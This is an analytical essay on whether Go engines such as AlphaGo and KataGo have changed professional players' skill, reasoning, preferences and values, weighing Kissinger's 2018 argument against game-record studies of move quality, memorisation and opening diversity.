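# Whether AI systems pursuing intended goals can change the values and thinking of the people who use them

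## The claim that AI can change its users' values, and the game behind it

Much AI safety research deals with systems that end up pursuing goals their designers never wanted. A system might also change how its users think and what they want or care about while faithfully pursuing the goal its designers intended. This could happen without anyone planning it and without any defect in the system.

Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, described the possibility that AI could change its users' values in a June 2018 essay for The Atlantic. His example was Go, a board game that computers had just mastered. Go is an unusually good test of the idea because a superhuman program arrived on a known date and, as Scientific American noted, tournament records go back to the 19th century.

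### Kissinger's three concerns

Kissinger nearly skipped the conference session where he first heard of a Go-playing program, and he admitted in *How the Enlightenment Ends* that he had no technical competence in AI. The essay lists three concerns. The first is that AI may produce results nobody intended, because a program lacks the context in which people give instructions. His example is Tay, a chatbot designed to chat like a 19-year-old girl, whose replies turned racist and sexist. The second is the claim this section examines: "in achieving intended goals, AI may change human thought processes and human values." The third is that AI may reach its intended goals but be unable to explain its conclusions.

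The claim that AI can change its users' values is based on AlphaGo, which succeeded completely at its task, unlike Tay, which failed. Kissinger thought AlphaGo's success had changed Go for everyone else who played it.

### Go, AlphaGo and what an engine shows

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White gets extra points, called komi, to compensate. In *Go Lives* (2026), the Go teacher Nate Morse tells the game designer Frank Lantz that a fair komi is about 7.5 points. A weaker player can also start with extra stones on the board as a handicap.

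Go has short rules, but Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, gives the number of possible positions as 10^170, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo and trained it in two stages. AlphaGo first learned from human experts' games which moves are plausible in a given position. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and the training reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, the program searched only the most promising lines of play and chose the move most likely to lead to a win.

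Nothing in that procedure measured what an opponent or a student would make of the move. Whatever AlphaGo did to Go players was influence as a side effect, a change in people that the system's objective neither rewards nor penalises. (Kissinger's essay gives the impression that the program started from the bare rules. That is true of its successor AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play, and of AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi as well.)

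In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Lee won only the fourth game, as Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported. The most famous moment was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. The move was so unconventional that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone proved to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. The following year Ke Jie of China lost to AlphaGo three games to none. Humans have not caught up since, and Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) treats a contest on even terms as no longer possible.

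Professional Go players now study with engines, programs that play Go and rate positions. One favourite is KataGo, an open-source engine that David Wu created. Fanatical Futurist (2026) describes how Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, uses it every morning. A blue spot on the digital board marks the engine's suggested move. Beside it is a win rate, the engine's estimate of the chance that a player wins from that position. KataGo also estimates the lead in points, but it gives no reasons for its suggestions. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," Shin says.

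The win rate is easy to misread. In July 2026 Shin played a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a win rate of 99%. Yet Morse estimates that professionals who take the same handicap against another engine, FineArt, lose roughly nine games in ten. Both figures can be right because the engine learns its estimates from games against itself. The 99% is the chance of winning if both sides play at the engine's level, which no human does. Shin won the match 2–1, though beforehand most observers would have counted a single win as a success.

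### From a single-minded program to changed values

Kissinger's argument about Go takes up only a few sentences. Written out as steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Before AI, people played Go for several purposes. They wanted to win, and they also wanted to learn strategies that might apply elsewhere in life.
2. The program has one purpose, which is to win.
3. It wins by playing in ways that humans had not conceived.
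4. People learn from the program.
5. So the game changes, and so does its effect on the people who play it.

Steps 2 and 3 are sound for AlphaGo. Step 1, a historical claim about why people played, sounds plausible, but Kissinger cites no player, teacher or text to support it. He leaves step 4 open, asking whether humans could learn the new moves now that a "new master" had demonstrated them. Yet he concludes flatly that AI has "changed both the game's nature and its impact."

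Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that anyone's values have changed. A player can copy the machine's different moves without adopting the purpose behind them. Musicians practise with metronomes, which only keep time, and do not come to care about regularity more than music. The argument also needs a mechanism that passes the program's single purpose on to the person.

Kissinger suggests a possible mechanism near the end of the essay, where he says that for humans games are about thinking as well as winning. He sees a danger in "treating a mathematical process as if it were a thought process" and then either mimicking it or simply accepting its results. Both would lead people to think less, or less well, but neither would obviously change what they think is worth pursuing. The mechanism therefore supports the essay's claim about "human thought processes" much better than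 its claim about "human values".

Other mechanisms might explain how AI could change players' values. A screen that shows a winning percentage for every move keeps winning constantly in view, but shows nothing about elegance or what the player learned. Competition could also shift the profession's values without changing any individual's. If players who study only to win beat those who study for other reasons, the second group gradually disappears from the top ranks. Kissinger considered neither mechanism, and both can be tested.

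A small piece of testimony from Lantz doesn't fit well with the idea that a machine with one purpose can only narrow a game. In 2016 AlphaGo made moves that looked slack to people because they gave up points for no visible reason. AlphaGo was maximising its chance of winning, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by thirty. Lantz took from this what he calls "almost like a deep moral lesson": people often try to crush an opponent when winning by a little would do. Kissinger feared that Go would stop teaching lessons of this kind, but Lantz learned this one from the machine because of its single objective. He has since come to doubt the lesson. Human players still find it more practical to count points, and Morse told him that KataGo takes points into account when it chooses moves and so no longer plays slack. The lesson therefore depended on which objective the engineers chose.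 This is one man's reflection, but it suggests that the details of an objective may matter more to users than the fact that the program has only one.

Kissinger writes in his essay that automation deals with means, whereas AI "deals with ends; it establishes its own objectives." This does not fit the claim about values, because a system that set its own objectives would not be achieving intended goals. It is also untrue of AlphaGo. The rules of Go define winning, DeepMind made winning the objective, and the program discovered only the means.

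Kissinger corrected this a year later in *The Metamorphosis* (2019), an article in The Atlantic written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computing dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wrote that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals", but thought that solving specific practical problems, one after another, might still transform human reasoning. The correction improves the claim about values. If people choose the goals, a rogue objective can't explain a change in users, so the explanation has to lie in how the system pursues the goal and what people do with the results.

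### The later books, and Yuk Hui's objection

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, in *The Age of AI* (2021), describe a cycle that fits Go well: humans define the goal, the machine finds a process for reaching it, and humans then study and adopt that process. Step 4, previously a question, is now an assertion. But by this time the emphasis had moved away from values and towards reason and the perception of reality. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), the moderator read out the book's prediction that AI "will alter our experience as reasoning beings". The discussion then turned to halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found by having a model screen a vast number of compounds. Kissinger said the researchers know that it works but not why, an example of his concern about unexplained conclusions.

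The tone had changed too. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, said the alarm of the 2018 essay was "nowhere to be found" in the book. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* (2021), an article by the same three men in The Wall Street Journal, still says that AI with an intended purpose can also have an unintended effect. But the effect it names is revealing aspects of reality that people had been unable to perceive, whereas in 2018 it had been a change in the people themselves. Some of the worry returned after the release of ChatGPT, when the three wrote of "a gap between human knowledge and human understanding" in The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (2023).

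*Genesis*, which Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie completed after Kissinger's death in 2023, returns to the subject. Its central question, quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), is "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" The book warns, in a line quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Genesis*, that opaque AI could bring back "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority." It advises making machines more human rather than humans more like machines, with different moral rules for different countries and even for different users, according to The Washington Times (2024). That advice is hard to follow if using AI can change people's values, as the 2018 essay suggests, because the values engineers build into machines may be ones that machines have already altered.

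In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), the philosopher Yuk Hui objects to the history in Kissinger's essay. Kissinger presents the Enlightenment as a set of philosophical insights that technology spread and that a new technology is now bringing to an end. Hui answers that the Enlightenment has not ended, because modern technology embodies its own forms of knowledge and rationality and carries the Enlightenment on as it spreads across the world. Hui adds that Kissinger omits that the Enlightenment was a political movement as well as an intellectual one, and that European powers used navigational and military technology to colonise much of the world. Hui also distrusts appeals to a single "humanity" and wants many ways of developing and using technology instead of one universal path.

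None of this refutes the claim about values, and Hui ends by taking the essay as an invitation to further thought. But it does make the claim harder to test. If technologies have always brought ways of reasoning with them, showing that Go engines changed how people think is not enough, because books of opening patterns and strict teachers did that too. Researchers would have to identify what engines change that earlier methods of study did not. They would also have to specify whose values they mean, since Korean professionals, American hobbyists and Kissinger himself may have wanted different things from Go before engines arrived.

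### Skill, reasoning, preferences and values

Kissinger mentions "thought processes" and "values" almost together. But at least four different things could change in someone who studies with an engine, and evidence that one has changed often doesn't show that another has.

| What changes | What it would look like in Go | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Players find better moves | Moves from before and after engines, rated by one yardstick, in games without engine help |
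| Ways of reasoning | Players look up an answer where they used to work one out, or weigh different features of the board | Players thinking aloud over unfamiliar positions, and the reasons they give |
| Preferences | Players choose or rank openings and styles differently | Choices between options that the player believes equally likely to win |
| Values | Players stop caring about Go as an art or a discipline and care only about results | What players will give up winning chances, money or time for, recorded at more than one date |

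Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves, in a study described by Scientific American, and found that human play improved after AlphaGo. That is a result about skill, which is easy to confuse with memory. In the second game of the July 2026 match, Shin Jin-seo steered into a long and notoriously complicated corner sequence and played it perfectly because, Morse says, he had already memorised KataGo's answers. An engine gives such moves its highest ratings, but they don't show that the player can find good moves in a position he has never seen.

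Reasoning can also get worse while results improve. Morse told Lantz that weaker players have become far too confident that a move is right if KataGo agrees with it. When he was learning, before strong engines were public, he would guess what had gone wrong in a game and try something else the next time. Today he tests a theory on KataGo, sees the score drop by three points where he expected a gain, and tries to work out why. You could not tell from a record of his moves which of these habits produced them.

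A change in preference may reflect only a change in belief. A professional who switches to an opening that engines favour now ranks it above the old one, so by the plain definition his preference has changed. But a new belief about which opening wins is enough to explain the switch, and he may want exactly what he wanted before. To detect a change of taste, a researcher would have to hold that belief fixed, for instance by offering him two openings that the engine rates as equal.

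A value change is a change in what someone holds to be worth pursuing for its own sake, and it usually comes more slowly than a change of preference. Most of the evidence is testimony, such as Lee Sedol's remark that he "learned Go as an art". towforce (2026), in *Article*, quoted the remark on a computer-chess forum from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Such remarks deserve weight because players know what they cared about better than any database could show. But Lee made his a decade after the match, and people tend to remember the past as neater than it was. Stronger evidence would be the same players' answers to the same questions before and after 2016, together with a record of what they gave up for the things they said they cared about.

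## Game records: whether professionals play better Go since AlphaGo

Kissinger's argument depends on people learning from the program, and in 2018 he left open whether they would. If professionals had kept playing as before after AlphaGo's win, there would be little reason to ask whether it had changed their values. A change in skill is also the easiest of the four to measure, because records of professional games include every move, and an engine can grade a move from 1955 as easily as a recent one.

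### Sixty-six flat years, then a rise

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's win rate after each of the two moves. The Decision Quality Index is 100% minus the difference between those win rates. For example, if KataGo's best move gives Black a 56% chance of winning and Black's actual move gives 53%, the index is 97%. A player who chooses KataGo's move scores 100%, even in a losing position.

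Shin and colleagues took each player's median index for each year and estimated the effect of the year while holding the player constant. The estimates stay nearly flat for 66 years, which the team had not expected, and rise sharply after 2016–17. In a footnote, they mention a possible exception in the first ten moves, where quality seems to have risen slightly during the 1980s and then fallen back. They suggest that players may have found better openings and then abandoned them because they could not tell how good those openings were.

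Despite the flat stretch, the professionals of 2015 may have been better than those of 1950. The method holds the player constant, so the year effects come from changes in the same people's play over their careers. The line would still be flat if each generation arrived stronger than the last and then stayed at its own level. Holding the player constant also makes the later rise more convincing evidence that existing professionals began to make better moves, because a wave of talented newcomers could not have produced it.

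The graph shows that the professionals' average rose by about 0.6 of a percentage point per move, but it doesn't show which players gained most. The narrow band around the line shows the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of players. The essayist Henrik Karlsson at first took the graph to show that, within a few years, the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest had been before AI. He corrected his essay after the writer Gwern pointed out the mistake.

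A second team, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), found a similar improvement. For *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, they graded 750,990 moves from 25,033 games that 1,242 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. Before the first open engine was released, the average move lowered a player's win rate by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards that gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Most of the improvement came from fewer and smaller blunders. Errors costing ten points or more fell by 0.15 to 0.50 per game, and the worst mistake in a game became four to seven points smaller. The gains were largest early in the game and among younger players.

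Neither study covers whole games. Shin and colleagues kept only the first 60 moves because their earlier work suggested that players had learned mostly in that part of the game. Choi and colleagues' totals work out to exactly 30 moves per game. A full game usually runs past 200 moves, so the two teams' agreement covers only the opening and perhaps the start of the middle game.

### What novelty contributed

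The title of the 2023 study attributes the improvement to novelty. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to their database. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a Novelty Index. If the first nine moves of a game repeat an earlier game and the tenth does not, the index is 50. A higher index means the players left known sequences sooner.

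The index ought to drift downwards over time. The more games there are on record, the longer it takes to play something new. It did drift down until AI arrived, and then it jumped. (This says little about variety, since a sequence can be new in March and standard by June.)

Shin and colleagues then ran a regression on 5,857,513 moves to see whether novelty and quality went together. It predicts a move's quality from whether the move came after the arrival of superhuman AI, whether it was the novel move of its game, and the combination of the two. It also allows for the player and the move number. The coefficients are in percentage points of win rate:

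- After AI: +0.598
- Novel move: −0.608
- After AI and novel: +0.515

Taking an ordinary move from before AI as zero, they give four averages:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 | +0.505 |

Before AI, a novel move was on average 0.608 points worse than an ordinary one. Afterwards it was only 0.093 points worse (0.608 minus 0.515). Novel moves played after AI were also about half a point better than ordinary moves from before AI.

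This result supports the title less than it seems to. The study counts only one move per game as novel, out of as many as 60 graded. An extra 0.515 points on one move in 60 accounts for less than 0.01 of the average gain of about 0.6, so nearly all the improvement came from ordinary moves. Novelty could still matter indirectly if leaving known sequences early leads to better moves later, but the regression doesn't test that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

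### The wait for Leela Zero

Professionals began to improve clearly only about a year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the open-source engine Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals played from January 2014 to March 2020. They measured the win rate that each move gave up, which is the Decision Quality Index reversed, so a lower figure means better play. The figure barely moved after AlphaGo's win and began to fall clearly only after Leela Zero was released on 25 October 2017.

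Shin and colleagues' explanation is that players could see only AlphaGo's moves, whereas Leela Zero also displayed the alternatives it had evaluated, with a win rate and predicted continuation for each. They call this access to the engine's "reasoning processes", but sequences and percentages don't give the reasons for a move. Karlsson doubts that reasoning had much to do with the improvement. On Go forums, he saw people use the software mainly to find the moves where their win rate dropped. He suspects that open engines helped because players could absorb enormous amounts of engine play without the rules of thumb that had held them back.

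A strong amateur who commented on the essay thought both could be true. The engine recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation. The player tries the refutation on the screen, sees it fail, and discovers which nearby stone made the difference. After doing this many times, the player recognises the pattern. A player can't do this with a fixed set of AlphaGo's games.

To check whether engines were responsible, the 2021 study compared professionals who had engines with those doing South Korea's compulsory military service. Most men serve for 18 to 24 months, largely confined to base and without a computer powerful enough to run an engine. Professionals with engines improved after October 2017, while those in the army showed no significant improvement except in a single month. The soldiers are the closest thing to a control group in the Go records, but they were also cut off from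 colleagues who were studying with engines. They could play at most one tournament a month, which makes their results noisier and a real improvement harder to detect. October 2017 is also an imperfect starting point, because Choi and colleagues date the first open engine, a weaker program called Leela, to February 2017.

Still, the timing is informative about Kissinger's claim. The public defeat he wrote about did little to improve professionals' measured skill, which rose when they had an engine they could consult every day.

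### Memorised patterns or better judgement

In their 2023 study, Shin and colleagues test in five ways whether players had simply memorized the engine's moves.

1. **Moves that differ from the engine's.** About 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's first choice. The team dropped them, and the remaining 60% still improved.
2. **Later moves.** By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that is new to the database, so nobody can have memorised the whole position. Quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20.
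3. **Replies to deviations.** If two players are following a memorised line and the opponent leaves it, memory should stop helping. The replies to such deviations also improved.
4. **Novel moves that differ from the engine's.** These too came earlier in the game after 2016.
5. **Added engine games.** The team inserted 600,000 moves from games that an engine played against itself, dated just before the arrival of superhuman AI. Anything players had copied from those games would no longer count as new. The trend in novelty hardly changed.

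(Karlsson reports the first test as showing that 40% of the improvement could have come from memory and 60% could not. The 40% is the share of moves that matched the engine. Nothing in the test divides up the improvement.)

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player, finds none of this persuasive and argues that the tests suit chess, where players memorise positions of the whole board. Go players memorise *joseki*, standard sequences for one corner or side. Early in the game the corners hardly affect each other, so two players can combine four familiar corners into a board that nobody has seen. In an example from the writer's own practice, the game had been "novel" for thirty moves by move 36, according to a database of 80,000 games, yet both players had memorised every move in its local setting.

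This undermines the second test, and also the fifth, because adding engine games removes copied whole-board sequences but not new combinations of copied corners. The replies in the third test have a similar problem. An early position often has more than ten moves that are about equally good, and professionals know most of them, so an opponent who picks the engine's third choice counts as deviating but surprises nobody. The first and fourth tests also assume that a memorised move would match KataGo's top choice, but players could have learned one of its other recommendations, or the top choice of a different engine such as Leela Zero, which many of them used first.

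Memorization can raise the score. Nordic Go Dojo's *How should we learn from the AI?* gives the example of a 49-move joseki that engines rate as even. Someone who has learned it can play all 49 moves without losing a point, but this doesn't make them a strong player, because an opponent can avoid the sequence.

So the five tests rule out memorising whole positions, which Go players don't do much anyway, but memorising local patterns remains a possible explanation. tuesdaybornwhale also says that improvement stops at move 60, before the decisive part of the game, and concludes that players copy patterns they don't understand well enough to use later. That conclusion is less well supported than the criticism of the tests.

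It is unclear when in the game the improvement stops. The claim about move 60 goes back to the 2021 study, which counts each player's moves separately. It found gains in each player's moves 1 to 50, which takes the game to about move 100, and none in moves 51 to 140. By tuesdaybornwhale's own description, players are well beyond memorised corners by move 100. But the 2023 study, which counts both players' moves together, suggests an earlier end. It divides the first 60 moves into six groups of ten and reports gains up to move 50, but gives no result for the last group. Improvement may therefore end near move 100 or not long after move 50, and the difference matters a good deal to the argument.

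The other problem is that the index measures mistakes in win rate, and a lost point lowers the win rate more in a close game than in a one-sided one. On an empty board, tuesdaybornwhale's home computer gives White a 60% win rate with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with a komi of 6.5, so one point is worth 16 percentage points. Once a player's win rate has fallen to 10%, a mistake can't lower it by 15 percentage points, and it takes a much bigger error to lower it by even a few. The essay uses this to explain why the index makes early mistakes look so bad. It also means that better play late in a one-sided game would barely register. If openings have improved, more games should reach the middle stage evenly balanced, when each lost point lowers the win rate most. Mistakes could then have become smaller even if the measured gap looks unchanged.

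By the same conversion, the improvement in the opening looks modest. A gain of 0.6 percentage points in win rate on each of a player's 30 moves adds up to 18 percentage points. At 16 percentage points per point of score, that is slightly more than one point on the board. One point can decide a close professional game, but it is a small part of the gap between professionals and engines.

Counting mistakes in points would avoid the trouble with win rates. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) does this for professional games since 2016, counting a move as an error if it lost more than three points. In games that were still close, professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. The error rate was 5–10% between moves 80 and 150, and nearly 15% between moves 170 and 190. This supports the view that the hard decisions come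 late. There are no matching error rates for games before 2016, so these results can't show whether professionals used to make more errors.

That study is mainly about a change of style, which does extend into the middle game. Cerioli and colleagues use KataGo to estimate who will end up owning each point of the board. They then add a stone at random and see which groups and contested areas shift together. Repeating this gives a network of dependencies, and its leading eigenvalue measures "strategic tension". Tension is high when many parts of the board are unsettled and depend on each other, so that a single move can affect several at once. Professionals since 2016 have kept tension higher than their predecessors did, and closer to the engines' level. General improvement doesn't explain this, because among ranked players tension falls as they get stronger.

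If professionals now handle harder positions without making more mistakes, they have become better at the middle game, but the study can't establish that they have improved. AlphaGo didn't start the trend, which began around 2008, when Go programs were still far weaker than professionals. However, tension peaked in 2016–2019.

*Matilda* (2026) describes a model that predicts which move a human will play, with and without the results of a KataGo search. The search results improve the predictions for professionals but not for amateurs. If today's professionals were mostly playing memorised engine moves, one would expect the search to help more with games from 2025 than with games from 2014–15, but it helped about equally. However, the model starts from a network that imitates human play and takes the era into account. That network may already predict the moves everyone has memorised, leaving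 little for the search to improve.

Players disagree about memorisation too. In Lantz's interview, Nate Morse says the main lesson engines taught people about openings is that players can leave any standard sequence early if something elsewhere on the board matters more. He thinks strong players now rely less on exact sequences and more on principles, with a few exceptions such as the "flying knife". This is nearly the opposite of what tuesdaybornwhale describes, though Morse admits he doesn't know much about how top professionals use engines.

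*how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a later essay by the same critic, says that convincing evidence would show players keeping up their higher level after leaving the moves they had copied. One reader replied that the opening may be where humans can learn the most from engines. The 2021 study had similarly suggested that middle-game positions are so complicated, and so unlike one another, that there may be few general lessons to take from one game to the next. If so, gains that end with the opening would reflect the nature of Go as well as players' study habits. Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment with unfamiliar positions, like the one in which researchers taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero.

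The data also end early. The Korean games stop in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero appeared, and the 2023 study stops in 2021. Most of those professionals had learned the game without engines. Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained more even in the first few years, so middle-game play may change once players who grew up with engines fill the top ranks.

### Grading players by the engine they copy

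All these studies use an engine to score the moves of players who had been studying with engines. If players learn to choose the moves an engine would choose, their scores will rise whether or not those moves are better.

This objection is much weaker for Go engines than it would be for most teachers, because the engines win. KataGo's evaluations are based on the results of games, and a professional who plays it without a handicap has almost no chance of winning. Other engines reached the same standard separately. Facebook AI (2019) reported that a prototype of its engine, ELF OpenGo, had beaten four professionals ranked in the world's top 30 by 20 games to none. If the players' moves have become more like those of a program that beats them so reliably, that is good evidence that the moves are better.

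Judging professionals' moves by an engine is not conclusive, because a superhuman player can still have blind spots. ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, long diagonal chases that beginners learn to read. Lantz recounts that Tony Wang and other researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo and found that KataGo misjudged nested groups of stones. A commenter on *how go players disempower themselves to ai* adds that a human player then used the trick against a live engine. Morse says that further training has since fixed the most obvious weaknesses of this kind. Cerioli and colleagues count such errors among the limits of their method, and warn that using KataGo as the reference may favour engines built like it. According to Morse, Shin Jin-seo sometimes points to a KataGo recommendation in his own commentaries and says that the engine is wrong.

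*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), a longer version of the Korean study, offers two checks on the measure, but both are weaker than they seem. The first is that winners' moves give up less win rate than losers' moves, which is almost guaranteed over a whole game. The winner's win rate starts near 50% and ends near 100%, so the loser's mistakes must add up to more, provided that the engine rates won games correctly. The second check shows that the measure can detect engine moves, which was not in doubt. It uses a 13-year-old professional who admitted to using an engine in an online match in 2020. Her moves gave up 1.02 percentage points on average in that game and 2.35 in her others.

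A more basic problem is that the engine's win rates assume both players are as strong as the engine. A human who chooses a sharp move with a 58% win rate but can't find the follow-up may do worse than one who chooses a quiet move with a 55% win rate, yet the Decision Quality Index counts the quiet move as a mistake.

Results between humans don't provide an independent check on whether professionals play better, because they measure only relative strength. If everybody improves at the same rate, the same people keep winning and the ratings hardly change. Games against an opponent whose strength stays fixed would help.

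### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. The match looks at first like a test of whether professionals have improved, because the engine doesn't get stronger along with the humans.

Shin Jin-seo lost the first game after KataGo opened with a very unusual approach to the corner. In Lantz's interview, Morse explains that Shin Jin-seo thought the engine was trying to exploit him. He played too cautiously, felt that he had to make up for it, and started a fight in the centre that he lost. In the second game he got through the complicated corner sequence he had memorised, then held his own in a fight late in the middle game. Morse says that no human had survived such a fight with KataGo before. Shin Jin-seo started the third game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he lost only seven points of his lead.

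He gave up some of those seven points on purpose. Morse describes him as trading part of his lead for a simpler position. Those moves would have lowered his score on the Decision Quality Index, although they were sensible for a human trying to beat KataGo.

This result counts against the view that professionals only copy openings, because a player who was lost without memorised moves would not have survived the fight in the second game. But Shin Jin-seo is the best player in the world by a wide margin, and Morse considers him the strongest human ever. Three of his games therefore can't show what has happened to professionals in general.

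The match doesn't even show that he is better than he would have been without engines, because there are no comparable results from before AI. No superhuman engine existed in 2015, so nobody had played one with a two-stone handicap. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie later played AlphaGo, a different program, without a handicap. Professionals lose nine out of ten two-stone games against FineArt, but those are casual online games at one minute per move, and these professionals also learned from engines. A champion of 2015 might have won two games in the match as well.

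The conditions also favoured the human. KataGo has a mode for handicap games that makes it play more aggressively, on the assumption that the opponent will read less deeply. Morse says that the organisers had turned some of these features down, and he thinks the engine might otherwise have won the second game. The sponsors plan to hold the match every year and may gradually make KataGo stronger. A stronger engine should make for better contests, but it will make it harder to tell from the results whether the humans are improving.

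## Game records: whether professional play has become more alike

Professionals who correct their mistakes with the same engine may end up playing the same moves. This would be homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what different people do, and it can happen even if every player only wants to win more games. Researchers can't detect it from one player's record, so they have to compare many players over many years.

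### The 3-3 invasion

Go players name the points near a corner by counting lines in from the two edges. A stone on the 4-4 point claims the corner only loosely, because an opponent can play underneath it at the 3-3 point and build a group that is safe from capture. The invader gets the corner, and the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. The wall helps the defender in later fights and makes nearby territory easier to surround, an advantage players call influence.

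Before AlphaGo, professionals thought this invasion was a bad trade in the opening. The invader gains a small, fixed amount of territory in the corner, while the opponent gets a wall that faces an almost empty board and can affect most of the game. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, explain how DeepMind's program avoided this problem. In the textbook sequence, the invader ends with a few exchanges that make the corner completely safe but also strengthen the wall. AlphaGo left those exchanges out, so it took the corner while giving the opponent only moderate influence. Its corner was slightly less secure, but AlphaGo could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later, and the opponent couldn't prevent both.

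By April 2017, at least one professional had tried the new invasion in an official game, and Kim Ji-seok, one of South Korea's top players, had won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's ideas. Both give the opponent a powerful wall, and players who use them are betting that the wall is worth less than it looks.

In one game that Baker and Fan describe, however, AlphaGo let White take three corners and relied on influence across the whole board. If the value of a wall depends so much on the position, players should have more openings to choose from, and some felt they did. "No move is impossible to play anymore," said the Chinese professional Zhou Ruiyang in a comment that DeepMind published with the article.

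### Four centuries of first moves

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) measures the variety of openings in 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Beheim removed handicap games and games with an AI player. The main analysis uses only Black's first move and White's reply, but when Beheim compared the first 50 moves of 6,000 randomly chosen games, the games fell into groups that largely matched those two moves. Allowing for the symmetry of the board, there are 16,902 possible pairs of first moves. Only 256 of them appear in the database, and eight account for 90% of the games.

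Simply counting the openings in use would give an opening that someone tried once the same weight as one that thousands of players chose. Beheim uses Shannon diversity instead:

exp(−Σ p log p)

Here p is the share of games that begin with a given opening, and the sum runs over all openings. The result is the effective number of openings, which is how many equally popular openings would give the same variety. Four openings with 25% of games each give 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the result is about 2.6. The effective number for the whole database is 11.1.

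To measure how fast openings change, Beheim uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each opening's share across two successive periods and measures how far each period lies from that average. Periods with identical shares score zero. The speed of change and the variety of openings can vary independently. For example, if the favourite opening drops from 70% to 10% while another climbs from 10% to 70%, the effective number of openings stays at 2.6 but the divergence is large.

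Variety reached 25.7 effective openings at one point between 1868 and 1945, an era of radical experiment in Japan. It fell steeply after the Second World War and recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s. From about 1985, one opening replaced many rarer ones, and variety reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. It rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. Divergence rose sharply in 2018 and later returned to its level before AlphaGo.

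So engines can't have caused the long decline. Beheim connects it to how players are organised. An algorithm can use records of who played whom to identify communities of players who mostly play one another. After the war, variety was highest when there were many small communities, and it fell as they gave way to a few large ones. In a well-connected profession, a good idea spreads so fast that its rivals may disappear before anyone has developed them. This explanation depends on a correlation across a handful of eras, and large databases of games arrived during the same decades, so the causes are hard to separate.

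Go professionals deferred to stronger players before they had strong engines, and one player's criticism could be enough to remove a move. Beheim gives an example from 1996, when Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised a particular eighth move in a popular opening. The move had been becoming more common and had a respectable record of wins, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards.

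Engines changed the first two moves little. Beheim's explanation is that humans and machines had already converged. Later engines learned without any human games, yet they tend to play the same families of openings that professionals had settled on during the 20th century. AlphaGo's openings would have surprised a player in 1916 much more than one in 2016.

Divergence compares each period's openings with those of the period just before it, so its return to normal after 2018 means that openings stopped changing quickly. This doesn't show that players went back to their old openings, because divergence would also spike and then fall if they switched to new ones in 2018 and kept them.

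### From the third move onwards

By contrast, Michelle Kim's February 2026 feature for MIT Technology Review, which Griffin (2026) reprinted as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, describes players memorising the same efficient openings from engines. Many told Kim that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to the engine's suggestions. In 2021, Ke Jie complained about watching the same opening moves over and over.

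Both accounts can be true, because variety in the first two moves is a poor guide to variety in the moves that follow. Suppose players use four pairs of first moves equally often and follow each with ten equally common continuations, which makes 40 sequences. Later they use five pairs equally often but only two continuations for each, which makes 10. The first two moves have become more varied, but the number of sequences has fallen by three-quarters. The 3-3 invasion is a change of this kind, because players normally put stones in the corners before invading, so the first two moves stay the same.

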